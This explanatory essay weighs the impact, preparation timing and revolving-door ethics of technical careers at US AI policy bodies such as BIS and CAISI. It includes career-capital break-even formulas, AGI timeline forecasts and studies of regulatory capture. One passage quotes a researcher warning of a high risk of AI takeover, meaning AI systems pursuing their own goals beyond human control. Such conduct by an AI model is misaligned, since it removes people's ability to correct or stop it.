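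Distrust of career staff lowers the engineer's impact in a similar way. Suppose political appointees in the invented example stop consulting civil servants, which halves the chance that she works on the important rule. Her expected contribution falls from 500 chips to 250 and the runner-up's from 400 to 200, so the difference between them falls from 100 to 50. If the post would otherwise have stayed empty, her impact also halves, but it is still five times what it would be if the runner-up would have filled the post.

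Spenkuch and colleagues studied officials who kept their authority but may have lost some motivation, so they did not measure this kind of loss, in which a distrusted expert may be highly motivated but have no authority. Applicants can try to find out which situation they would be in by asking former staff when a senior official last changed a decision because of technical advice.

### Can joining do harm?

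A capable official makes bad policies more effective as well as good ones. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of accidentally doing harm is higher in government than in most other AI governance work. It warns in particular about giving false reassurance, politicising AI safety and suppressing beneficial technology. These warnings are its advisers' judgement, and nobody appears to have measured how often technical staff cause such harm.

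False reassurance is a particular danger in testing. An evaluator might run a model with poor prompts, miss a dangerous ability and report that she found nothing. Even a careful result can mislead if a company or politician shortens "the model failed these ten hacking tasks" to "the government has tested it". The public may then worry less, especially if the scientists have good reputations, even though CAISI tested only a few abilities and could not have stopped the release.

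Politicising AI safety could do damage over a longer period. If most technical experts who worry about advanced AI work for one party, the other party may start to treat the subject as its opponents' cause. An aide could help her senator win a vote this year but make it harder to pass a bipartisan law later. This is a reason to be careful about attacking opponents publicly, and perhaps for some experts to work with each party.

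Technical staff can also make a bad rule last longer. A badly chosen threshold might block chips for medical research while missing the ones that matter for weapons. Once companies have bought software and hired lawyers to comply with the rule, some may prefer to keep it. 80,000 Hours notes that reversing a harmful government policy is much harder than correcting a mistaken think tank report. For example, most of the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations long after the administration abandoned it.

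80,000 Hours advises people to rule out actions that might do great damage, learn from experienced colleagues and take on projects that match their abilities. An engineer who has never worked on export rules could start by checking classifications, where a supervisor can correct her, before she proposes a new threshold. This would limit the harm from any mistaken ideas, though she would also do less good at first if her ideas were right.

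The usual reply to these worries is that the government will make the decisions anyway. If every engineer with doubts about a chip rule refuses to work on it, BIS will write it with people who have no doubts or no engineering knowledge. Spenkuch and colleagues cite a senior American diplomat who left his post after President Trump decided to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement, but encouraged his colleagues to stay and make things "a little bit better, a little bit at a time".

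An estimate of an official's impact depends on what her replacement would have done. An engineer who processes licences under a policy she dislikes is responsible for some harm, but if her replacement would have approved the same sales without the inspections she requires, she has reduced the total harm. This argument works best for routine work that somebody will certainly do.

The argument that someone else would do the job anyway is weaker when the harm depends on a particular official. Suppose an agency wants a respected scientist to endorse a superficial test of a new model. If she refuses and the agency can't find anyone else the public would believe, the public won't be falsely reassured, so it would be better to leave the post empty than to fill it.

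## Is it worth building career capital before doing the important work?

Most influence over AI policy takes time to acquire. A technical person who starts working on AI policy now may have little say in it. She may have much more if she first spends several years gaining experience elsewhere, provided the important decisions are still open by then.

### The case for preparing first

80,000 Hours argues for building career capital first because policy work depends on personal networks and on knowledge that people rarely write down. Politicians have no time to master every subject, so they rely on people they trust, and they often make decisions in informal conversations. A newcomer has to learn which aide can really stop a bill, or when an agency's "concerns" amount to a refusal. A job unrelated to AI can teach her this, so it may lead to more influence over AI later than a job that sounds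 more relevant but brings few contacts.

The organisation suggests asking, for any job, whom you would meet, what you would learn about how officials think, which skills you would practise and how strong a credential you would leave with. A security clearance counts as a credential because it makes the holder more competitive for other jobs that need one. Flexibility also matters, because an aide associated with only one party or issue has fewer options for the next job.

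Preparation also matters because policy windows can open suddenly and close quickly. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It passed meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his novel about the meat industry. Someone who starts learning the subject when a six-week window opens will probably miss it. According to 80,000 Hours, people who had worked on biosecurity for years became trusted advisers almost overnight during COVID-19.

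Wildeford (2026), in *Policy career planning in the age of imminent superintelligence*, draws a different lesson from the pandemic. Some of the people who mattered most in March 2020 had spent years writing plans for such an outbreak, but others had no special preparation and were in the right place and reacted quickly. Nobody seems to have counted how many people were in each group. If Wildeford is right, a junior job in an office that handles crises may prepare someone better than several years of study elsewhere.

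80,000 Hours makes an exception for people who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years. It advises them to focus on AI sooner while still building some career capital, for example through a fellowship, a congressional job or a short master's degree. It generally advises against PhDs for policy careers because they can take six years or more. The exceptions are people who have already started one and those who want research-heavy work or an agency job where a doctorate helps.

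80,000 Hours advises against starting in a low-level civil-service job because promotion is slow, but it thinks the civil service can suit people who already have a lot of relevant experience or a fairly senior post. The advice therefore applies less to an engineer with ten years at a chip company who can enter BIS at a high grade than to a new graduate. The advice also depends on junior work mattering mainly as a route to senior work, which is less true of a licensing officer who reviews chip exports from her first year.

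### How the advice has changed since 2019

In *Working in US AI policy* (2019), 80,000 Hours saw room for hundreds of people to build expertise for jobs that "may one day" let them work on the most relevant parts of AI policy. It based its advice on conversations with about a dozen officials, congressional staff and outside advisers, as well as AI researchers and foundation staff. When it revised the article in July 2023, it dropped the words "one day". The revised version still suggested that someone might start in a Defense Department job unrelated to AI, but added that experience with AI or other emerging technology might now be an advantage.

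A separate review that year described three kinds of government career, in which people climb the ranks, move in and out of government as specialists, or take a job purely for its immediate impact. 80,000 Hours did not generally recommend planning for immediate impact, and advised people early in their careers not to aim for one specific job.

80,000 Hours shifted its own work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, in March 2025. One reason it gave was the chance to influence AGI "before laws and norms are set in place". The three-to-five-year exception appears in its November 2025 guide. In February 2026 it still recommended career capital over specialisation, but warned against lengthy prerequisites such as PhDs. Three months later its co-founder Benjamin Todd told Qureshi (2026) that people could get into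 policy and government jobs within a couple of months, even without a background in AI.

The organisation still gives the same basic advice, but it now favours much shorter preparation. It gives faster AI progress as the reason, not new evidence about how policy careers develop. Someone who disagrees with its view of AI progress therefore has little reason to shorten their preparation.

### How much better must later work be?

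Suppose an engineer's work on AI policy can matter for the next T years. If she starts now and achieves one unit a year, she achieves T units in total. If she spends k years preparing, she has T − k years left, and each of them must be m times as productive for her to come out even:

m × (T − k) = T, so m = T ÷ (T − k)

If an engineer spends three of ten available years preparing, her later work has to be about 1.4 times as effective (10 ÷ 7) to match starting immediately. If she spends three of four years preparing, it has to be four times as effective. If the preparation lasts as long as the opportunity, no improvement can make up for the delay.

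The opportunity may also close early. Congress might settle the question, or a new administration might abolish the office she hoped to join. If this has the same chance p of happening at the end of each year, the chance that the opportunity is still open after t years is (1 − p)^t. Adding up those chances for the years she would work gives a new break-even point:

m = (1 − s^T) ÷ (s^k − s^T), where s = 1 − p

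| Yearly chance that the opportunity closes | Three years' preparation out of ten | Three years' preparation out of four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 5.8 |

These figures assume she achieves nothing while she prepares. If each year of preparation is instead worth a fraction u of a year's direct work, the simple formula becomes:

m = (T − u × k) ÷ (T − k)

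If a year of preparation is half as valuable as a year of direct work (u = 0.5), the break-even point for spending three of four years preparing falls from 4 to 2.5. For three of ten years, it falls from 1.4 to 1.2. It therefore matters more that the preparation is useful in itself when there is less time.

Wildeford objects to picturing a career as steady yearly output because he expects a few unpredictable windows of opportunity to account for most of a person's impact on AI policy. The simple formula still works on average if a window is equally likely to open in any year, since someone who spends three years out of ten preparing will miss about three windows in ten. Unpredictable windows make a career riskier, but they favour an early start only if more of them open soon than later, as Wildeford expects.

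The same reasoning can help the engineer decide when to stop preparing. Suppose she wants to influence a single decision, and each year of delay cuts her chance of being in time to influence it by a fifth. Another year of preparation is just worth it if it makes her 30% more effective (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04), but not if it makes her only 20% more effective (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). People usually learn most in their first year or two in a new field, so this tends to favour short preparation.

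### What current forecasts imply

Forecasts of how long the useful period will last vary widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that does nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost.

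The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters' median was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply only about a 20% chance by 2039.

Paul Christiano, who was CAISI's head of AI safety in July, is far more worried. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him telling an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", by which he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), so he has changed his mind.

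Christiano and the panel were not forecasting the same event, and a high risk of takeover by 2029 still leaves some chance that useful work continues for decades. Nor does AGI have to mark the end of useful policy work. But the dates give a reasonable range for testing career plans. The table shows how many times more effective each kind of preparation must make someone who could otherwise start now, if work stops mattering in 2029, 2039 or 2050:

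| Preparation | Until 2029 | Until 2039 | Until 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month course | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One-year fellowship | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Two-year master's degree | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Three-year law degree | Too late | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Six-year PhD | Too late | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Ten years climbing the civil service | Too late | 4.3 | 1.7 |

AGI forecasts barely affect the case for a short course. They matter somewhat for a fellowship, though the figure of 1.5 is too high for one in Congress, where fellows do useful work during the year. They are decisive for a PhD or years of gradual promotion. A graduate choosing between a doctorate and a Senate office therefore has to decide which forecast to believe, while an engineer who already qualifies for a job at CAISI or BIS can apply without settling that question.

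Someone unsure about the dates can average over them. Suppose she thinks useful work is equally likely to last three years or 24. Starting now gives her 13.5 useful years on average, and starting after a six-year PhD gives her nine, so the PhD must make her 1.5 times as effective to match starting now. The longer scenario affects the averages more because it contains far more years.

But a year in the short scenario may matter more than a year in the long one. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd described the argument that if AGI comes soon, the world will be less prepared and each person's work will count for more. If the three-year scenario matters as much in total as the 24-year one, the same PhD makes her miss all of the short scenario and a quarter of the long one, so it must make her about 2.7 times as effective to be worth doing.

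Todd counters that a student can do little about AGI if it arrives in 2029 but a lot if it arrives in the mid-2030s. He therefore advises most younger people to plan for slightly longer timelines. He thinks established people can focus on short timelines because they have less to gain from more preparation.

The forecasts change quickly. The median expert on the panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the panel may have underestimated the pace. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that several prominent forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and that two of them moved their dates earlier again in 2026. A student who started a PhD because of the 2025 forecasts could have regretted it within a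 year, which is a reason to prefer plans that are easy to revise.

### Does the preparation pay off?

The calculations show how much better later work must be to justify building career capital first, but they don't estimate how much better it is. Todd guesses that someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential government position may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, though this only applies to people who succeed in reaching such a position.

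This calculation uses the lower figure and assumes that success makes a person ten times as effective, while failure leaves her no better than when she started. For ten years of building career capital to break even, she needs about an 8% chance of success if useful work lasts until 2050, and a 37% chance if it lasts only until 2039.

Estimates of the chance of reaching a senior post are rough. 80,000 Hours once assumed about 10% for a typical entrant, which would make working up to such a post only slightly better than break-even in the 2050 case. It also used a simple model in which federal employees in Washington spend an average of 6% of their careers in the Senior Executive Service, the rank just below political appointees. Dividing the article's figure of about 7,000 such posts by its 370,000 federal employees in Washington gives closer to 2%, so the estimate depends heavily on who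 is counted as competing for the posts. 80,000 Hours expected its own readers to do better than average.

The same article tried to measure senior officials' influence by dividing the federal budget among them. This gave $142 million a year for each senior executive or political appointee, compared with $4.6 million for each federal employee in Washington, a ratio of about 31. But the ratio only reflects that there are about 31 times as many employees as senior officials, so it would be the same even if the senior officials had no say over the budget.

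Some evidence links credentials to senior jobs. Under President Biden, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had degrees from Ivy League universities, compared with 21% in President Trump's first term. The degrees may have helped, or the universities may have admitted people who would have done well anyway. The difference between administrations also shows that a credential can lose some of its value after an election.

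Several careers show how earlier experience can help. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team and then moved into AI ethics. She later led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Wildeford, who warns against credentials that take a long time to earn, spent five years as a data scientist and software engineer before he helped found one AI policy organisation and became head of policy at another, according to *Peter Wildeford*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. Dean Ball's AI Action Plan also drew on research from before he joined the White House.

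All three brought something valuable from earlier work, and none of these accounts involves spending many years working up through the ranks of a federal agency. But successful people are easy to find, and a few examples don't show how often a route works.

Employers' opinions are only slightly more useful here. Todd says that 80,000 Hours has asked organisations it considers impactful which staff they lack, and that many named operations staff, such as people who work in management, hiring and accounting. He also sees a large need for people in communications, policy and government. This suggests which skills are scarce, but it doesn't show whether two years answering letters in a congressional office would help an engineer acquire them.

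### The people who are missing from success stories

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a career path only by the people who succeeded in it. Suppose 100 engineers take junior policy jobs and ten of them hold senior posts a decade later. A researcher interviews only those ten, and all of them say their early jobs were essential, but the other 90 had the same early jobs. If ten of every 100 engineers who went straight into AI work also reached senior posts, the early jobs made no difference to the odds.

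When 80,000 Hours interviewed federal employees, most of those at middle and senior levels could describe a large positive impact, such as saving the public hundreds of millions of dollars. The organisation said it had been unable to check these stories, and people who had achieved little were probably less likely to reach those levels or stay in government. The interviewees also thought they had done good more often by stopping accidentally harmful policies than by achieving something remarkable, which is a less flattering claim and perhaps a more credible one.

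Advice to hurry has the same bias. Todd says that people who followed his organisation's advice to start working on AI around 2016 are now often in senior positions. Wildeford has seen many people go from knowing very little to being a leading expert on a narrow policy question in 12 months, and recommends studying how they did it. Neither says how many people tried and failed. Wildeford's claim is plausible for new subjects where nobody has much of a head start, but less so for export licensing, where BIS asks senior candidates for experience with the licensing system.

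A fairer test would follow everyone who started in the same year, including those who left. The federal personnel records that Spenkuch and colleagues used to study procurement officers could show how long engineers at the Commerce Department took to reach each grade, and how many left before reaching it. Researchers would still need another way to find out whether those promoted had any influence.

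### What can go wrong while preparing?

Technical knowledge goes out of date. An engineer who leaves an AI company for a general job in Congress may know little about the newest models three years later, when she hopes to use her expertise. 80,000 Hours says that most policy jobs require someone who understands how AI works, not a leading researcher. Outdated knowledge is therefore less of a worry for a committee aide, who can keep up by reading and talking to experts, than for someone who wants to test models at CAISI and needs to keep practising.

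Contacts can lose their value even faster. 80,000 Hours warns that government staff may have to rebuild their relationships repeatedly as colleagues and bosses leave, as many have at BIS. Many officials who leave, though, go to think tanks or contractors while their party is out of power and return when it wins, so an aide to the minority party may have powerful friends after the next election. But she has to wait for that election, and someone who expects the decisive moment by 2029 has only one presidential election left before then.

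People's values may also drift. An engineer who joined the government to reduce the risks of AI may care more after five years about her promotion or her agency's reputation. 80,000 Hours cautions that most of her colleagues will not treat AI safety as a priority, which can make it hard to keep her work focused on it. Its 2023 review also raised the worry that people with strong ties to AI companies may find it difficult to argue for slowing AI development.

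A change of mind can be a good thing, since she may have learned that her original views were wrong. She could write down at the start which policies she supports and why. If she later changes her mind and can name the evidence that persuaded her, she has probably learned something. If she can't, the change may have more to do with the people around her.

Preparation can also go on indefinitely, because there is always another degree or a slightly better job to get first. 80,000 Hours thinks people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. Todd suggests reassessing after a year or two, and Wildeford suggests planning only a few months at a time. Wildeford's interval is hard to reconcile with government hiring, because a security clearance alone can take longer, but either rule is better than an open-ended plan.

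The best way to address all four worries is to find a job that is useful now and also builds career capital. A licensing officer examines real chip exports while she learns how departments settle disputes. A tester at CAISI keeps her technical skills while she gets to know officials. In the formula, u is close to 1 for such jobs, so the later work hardly has to be better. These jobs are hard to get, given BIS's experience rules and CAISI's recent lack of vacancies.

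### In what order should someone take these jobs?

In 2023, 80,000 Hours recommended a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington. It argued that the companies had more immediate influence over AI, that their staff learned more about it, and that moving from a company into government would be fairly easy. But Collin Burns was removed from the top job at CAISI, reportedly in part because he came from Anthropic, which is a reason to doubt that the move is easy. 80,000 Hours still counts work at AI companies as a good credential. Someone who plans to move into government might consider how officials regard a particular company before joining it.

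80,000 Hours describes a common path in Congress from a member's personal office to a committee. Junior think tank jobs can lead to congressional ones, and junior researchers sometimes follow a senior colleague into a new administration. Campaign work can also lead to a staff job if the candidate wins. People in state jobs learn how federal programmes work in practice, though contacts in one state may be of little use in Washington. These sequences come from advisers' knowledge of the field and are better read as possibilities than as a timetable.

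Todd thinks people who want to move quickly into AI work need to spend a year or two building a skill elsewhere only if they apply for jobs and receive no offers. Before applying, he suggests taking a short course on the main problems and organisations, then talking to people who do the work and asking them what would make someone the strongest possible candidate in three months. He then recommends applying for many jobs and fellowships while producing something to show employers, such as an analysis of a proposed rule. He admits that many of these jobs attract a lot of applicants for each place.

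Applying before getting more training makes particular sense for engineers with several years' experience, who may already have more career capital than they realise. An application to BIS takes a résumé and an afternoon of online tests, whereas an unnecessary master's degree takes two years. If BIS rejects an engineer for lack of export experience, she learns what preparation she needs, and a compliance job at a chip company may provide it faster than another degree.

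## Where do technical officials go afterwards, and what does that do to policy?

Many people who work at BIS, CAISI or the White House later join a company, law firm or consultancy that deals with their old colleagues. People call this movement between government and the companies it regulates the revolving door.

### From BIS to law firms and consultancies

Export rules are so complicated that companies will pay for advice from someone who helped write them. Aaron Amundson spent 19 years at BIS, where he ran the division that handles computers and encryption and implemented new controls on AI processors. He now advises companies on the same subjects at Latham & Watkins, according to the firm's *Former US Commerce Department Bureau of Industry and Security Leader Joins Latham* (2025). Chris Chamberlain, a specialist in the rules on chip-making equipment, left BIS for Morrison Foerster three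 months before Amundson's move, as Bloomberg Law's *Morrison Foerster Recruits Commerce's Chamberlain in Washington* (2025) reported. Jason Lebowitz, a lawyer who had advised on export controls at Commerce, joined Chamberlain at the firm in May 2026, according to Morrison Foerster (2026).

Political appointees make the same move. Thea Kendler, who led export policy and licensing under President Biden, joined a law firm and brought her senior adviser with her, according to Mayer Brown's *Former Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, Thea Kendler* (2025). Matthew Axelrod, her counterpart in enforcement, also joined a law firm, according to Gibson Dunn's *Former Commerce Department Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew Axelrod*.

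Consultancies hire former officials too. Kevin Kurland joined one in January 2026 after almost three decades at BIS, where he was deputy head of enforcement for most of the last five years. Beacon Global Strategies (2026) quotes him as saying that business leaders need advisers who can help them "anticipate regulatory shifts and inform policy decisions before they happen".

When Akin hired Steven Emme, BIS's former chief strategy officer, it named six other former BIS officials in its trade practice (Akin 2025). Two of them had run the offices for national security controls and nonproliferation, which hire many of BIS's engineers.

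Most of these people are lawyers or managers. Amundson's degrees, for example, are in law, international affairs and French. Law firms announce prominent hires to attract clients, but chip companies rarely announce that they have hired a licensing engineer as a compliance manager. The named cases are therefore much better evidence of where senior officials go than of where engineers go.

### From CAISI and the White House to AI companies

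Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025. Under her, the institute had agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She now leads Anthropic's work on socially beneficial uses of AI, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. There is no public sign that she favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI, its main competitor, signed an agreement too.

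Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls his former employer, in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The foundation said he remained a senior technical adviser at CAISI and would recuse himself there from all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI. OpenAI's safety committee gains a highly qualified member, but the recusal keeps one of CAISI's best-known researchers out of the centre's main work.

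Several White House advisers have also moved to AI companies:

- Sihao Huang led the AI team at OSTP, the White House science office, where his work included semiconductors. In September 2026 he became Anthropic's head of frontier compute strategy.
- Thomas Lind worked on AI policy for the national cyber director. OpenAI confirmed around the start of October that he had joined its national security policy team.
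- Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council and then joined Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*.
- Dean Ball, who drafted the AI Action Plan, went from OSTP to a think tank. OpenAI then hired him to lead a new policy team, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported.

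At least two former Trump officials took senior posts at Anthropic in 2026 and at least three at OpenAI, according to *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. One of the two at Anthropic, the board member Chris Liddell, served in Trump's first term.

The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, gives a much larger count. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) reports that over 100 senior Biden officials went to the AI industry, including 22 to OpenAI. The group's tracker, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), acknowledges that some may have been pushed out of government. The total covers senior officials in general, not technical staff, and it would be more informative alongside the number who went elsewhere.

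Companies hire some of these people for reasons other than influencing policy. AI developers have recruited from US intelligence agencies to protect themselves against foreign spies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the rules forbid

The main conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime for an official to take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect her finances. It also covers the finances of her spouse, her minor children, any organisation she serves as a director, and any company she is negotiating with about a job. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI's business, so a CAISI official who was also a Foundation director would have a financial interest in OpenAI under the law even if he owned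 no shares.

Section 207 covers people who have left. Together with the government's ethics regulations, the two laws create these main limits:

| Situation | What the official may not do | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares in a company, or is discussing a job there | Work on matters that affect the company's finances | Until she sells the shares or the talks end |
| Recently worked for a company | Work on a matter in which the company is a party, such as a testing agreement, unless her agency authorises it | One year after leaving the company |
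| Received a special payment of over $10,000 from the company before entering government | Work on a matter in which the company is a party, unless her agency waives the rule | Two years after the payment |
| Has left government after working on a specific case | Contact the government for someone else to influence that case | Permanently |
| Has left government after supervising a specific case in her last year | The same | Two years |
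| Has left a senior post | Contact her old agency for someone else to seek official action on any matter | One year |

The permanent ban covers specific cases with named parties, such as a licence application, but usually not general rules about chips. An engineer who set a chip threshold at BIS could therefore ask the bureau to change it soon after joining a chip company, unless she had been senior enough for the one-year ban. That ban depends on basic pay and rank, and generally doesn't cover ordinary engineers.

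The bans also apply to contact with the government, but not to most behind-the-scenes advice. A former licensing officer can tell a colleague how to word an application even when she may not send it herself. The law further exempts communications that only provide scientific or technical information, if the agency's procedures allow them.

President Biden required his political appointees to sign a stricter ethics pledge. It barred them from matters involving their former employers for two years, and barred senior appointees from helping others lobby behind the scenes for a year after leaving government. President Trump revoked the pledge on the first day of his second term and does not appear to have replaced it, so in 2026 appointees seem to face mainly the same statutes and regulations as civil servants.

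### A researcher with unvested shares

Suppose an AI developer gives a researcher shares worth $1.2 million that vest (become hers) in equal monthly instalments over four years. She leaves for CAISI after two years, when half have vested. Real schedules vary. A former Anthropic employee who resigned after four months told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that nothing vests there in the first six months.

She would normally lose the $600,000 of unvested shares, or $300,000 for each of the next two years. That is well over CAISI's top salary, and she would also give up her old salary.

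She might ask the company to let the shares keep vesting while she is in government. But she would then have a financial interest in the company throughout her time at CAISI, and another criminal law forbids outside employers from supplementing a federal salary. If the company instead releases $100,000 of the unvested shares early as a special favour, she may have to stay out of matters involving the company for two years rather than one.

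She also has to decide what to do with her $600,000 of vested shares. If she keeps them, she cannot test the company's models. She may also have to avoid testing its competitors' models, because customers could switch to another developer after a bad result for one. The ethics rules exempt holdings of up to $15,000 in a company that is a party to the matter, but only if its shares are publicly traded.

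Selling solves this problem, though a private company may restrict when and to whom she can sell. If the shares were worth $200,000 when they vested, her gain is $400,000, and she would owe $80,000 at a 20% tax rate. She can postpone that tax if the government certifies before the sale that she has to sell, and if she reinvests the money in Treasury bonds or diversified funds within 60 days.

Even then, she normally stays out of matters involving her old employer for the first year. If she spends two years at CAISI and divides her time equally among five developers, the rule affects a tenth of her work (one developer in five, for half the time). Keeping the shares would affect at least a fifth of it, and probably much more if most of her work compares one company's models with another's.

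Near the end of the second year, a rival developer offers her a job. As soon as she and the rival begin discussing it, she has to stop working on matters that affect the rival. After she moves, she is permanently barred from contacting the government on the rival's behalf about a particular evaluation she worked on. She can still help the rival prepare for its next CAISI test, provided she reveals no confidential information, and she will know better than most people what the testers look for.

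### Does the prospect of a job change officials' decisions?

The rules on job talks apply only once an official starts looking for work or a company approaches her, so they don't cover an official who is lenient for years because she hopes for an offer.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, looked for this behaviour among US patent examiners. Many examiners later join law firms that file patent applications, so the researchers compared the examiners' decisions on applications from their future employers with their decisions on applications from other firms. They allowed for differences in how lenient examiners are overall and in the quality of firms' applications.

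Patent examiners granted roughly 13–18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient with other firms they might have wanted to join, which the researchers inferred from location. This makes it less likely that they granted more patents because they understood their future employer's applications better. The effect was strongest when the firms were hiring, and the extra patents tended to be of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

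A licensing officer at BIS who later joins a trade law firm is in a similar position. If she would normally approve 70 of 100 applications from the firm's clients, the same bias would raise the number to between 79 and 83. Reviewers in other departments might catch some of the extra approvals. Nobody seems to have tested for this bias at BIS.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists brought in immediately fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year. They knew as much about policy as before, so clients had evidently been paying for their connection to the senator.

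Expertise also has some value. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) found that lobbyists who knew a particular issue earned more, but those with political connections earned a considerably larger premium. Lobbyists also tended to switch subjects when politicians they knew moved to new committees. Both studies are about lobbying Congress, where personal access probably matters more than it does in classifying a chip for export.

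If employers hire for skill, being strict may improve an official's job prospects. A law firm that defends companies against regulators has good reason to hire the government lawyer who was most effective against its clients. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, which covers 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. They judged how aggressively the lawyers had handled 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, using measures such as the damages recovered and whether the agency pursued the chief executive. Lawyers who later joined private firms that defend such cases had been more aggressive overall, though there was some evidence of the opposite among those based in Washington.

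Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) reached a similar conclusion about bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. This fits the idea that strict rules make a regulator's knowledge more valuable, but fits poorly with the idea that banks reward regulators for being lenient.

The patent and securities studies may both be right, because the officials had different ways of impressing a future employer. A trial lawyer can do it by winning a difficult case in public, but an examiner who refuses a patent mostly creates work for the firm she hopes to join.

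CAISI's testers resemble the trial lawyers in one respect, because an AI company hiring security researchers will be impressed by someone who found a serious flaw in its product. But it may be less pleased if that person also wants CAISI to publish the flaw. Licensing officers are closer to patent examiners, so leniency is probably a greater danger at BIS, though this is a guess from comparable jobs, not a measured difference between the agencies.

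### What companies gain and agencies lose

A former official can make an AI company easier for the government to deal with. Someone who has tested models at CAISI knows what its staff need, can persuade engineers to provide it before a deadline, and may also improve the company's safety work. Michelle Nie Duncan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told 财联社 that officials who want to shape how society governs AI often have more influence inside the leading companies than in government. Duncan also mentioned a financial attraction, the chance to join before what could be some of the largest stock market listings in history.

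Nie Duncan pointed out that the administration can affect AI developers through government purchases, export controls and supply-chain designations, and has shown it is willing to. A former official who can explain how such decisions are made is therefore useful to these companies even if she never lobbies anyone.

When a technical official leaves, her agency loses her knowledge. Many experienced staff have left BIS since 2024. In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, industry lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026) expect the bureau to keep writing simpler rules "by choice or necessity". They advise exporters to use the loss of institutional memory to argue for new approaches, because the new officials are less attached to the old approaches.

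The article is advice to clients, not a study, and simpler rules could be an improvement. But if it is right, departures help industry, because companies can hire the people who understand the old rules and face officials who are less able to explain why those rules exist. According to the article, BIS has also cut back communication between its staff and industry. That probably makes former insiders more valuable.

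Short stays reduce how much work CAISI can do, even when nobody behaves improperly. If a new tester needs six months to become useful, training takes up a quarter of a two-year appointment but only an eighth of a four-year one. Keeping people longer would therefore increase testing without adding posts.

Longer bans on working for industry are one possible remedy, but they could make recruitment harder. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) compared American states with and without such restrictions on the commissioners who regulate electricity and other utilities. Commissioners in states with restrictions were less likely to take private-sector jobs afterwards, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. States that adopt restrictions may differ in other ways, so the laws did not necessarily cause these differences. Still, a researcher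 who has already given up $600,000 in shares might well refuse a job at CAISI that also kept her out of the industry for two years after leaving.

### Do people come back?

Some officials later return to government. Emme worked at BIS on an earlier reform of defence export controls, moved to Akin, went back to BIS as chief of staff and chief strategy officer, and then rejoined Akin. Chris Fall ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term before becoming director of CAISI, according to Mitchell. Both are senior people with political or legal careers, and there seems to be no count of how many engineers return.

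Officials on loan from an outside employer can move into government and back more easily. Ben Buchanan joined the Biden White House from Georgetown University, which kept paying his salary and benefits while the government reimbursed it each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. But he still faced questions about outside interests. His research centre at Georgetown got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

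Career civil servants who leave government after three years of qualifying service can generally apply at any later time for vacancies restricted to current and former civil servants. A term appointment like those at CAISI does not normally give this right, so a tester who leaves for industry may have to compete with the public to return.

Ties to a company can be a bigger obstacle than the hiring rules. They reportedly were for Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher who lost the top job at CAISI. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

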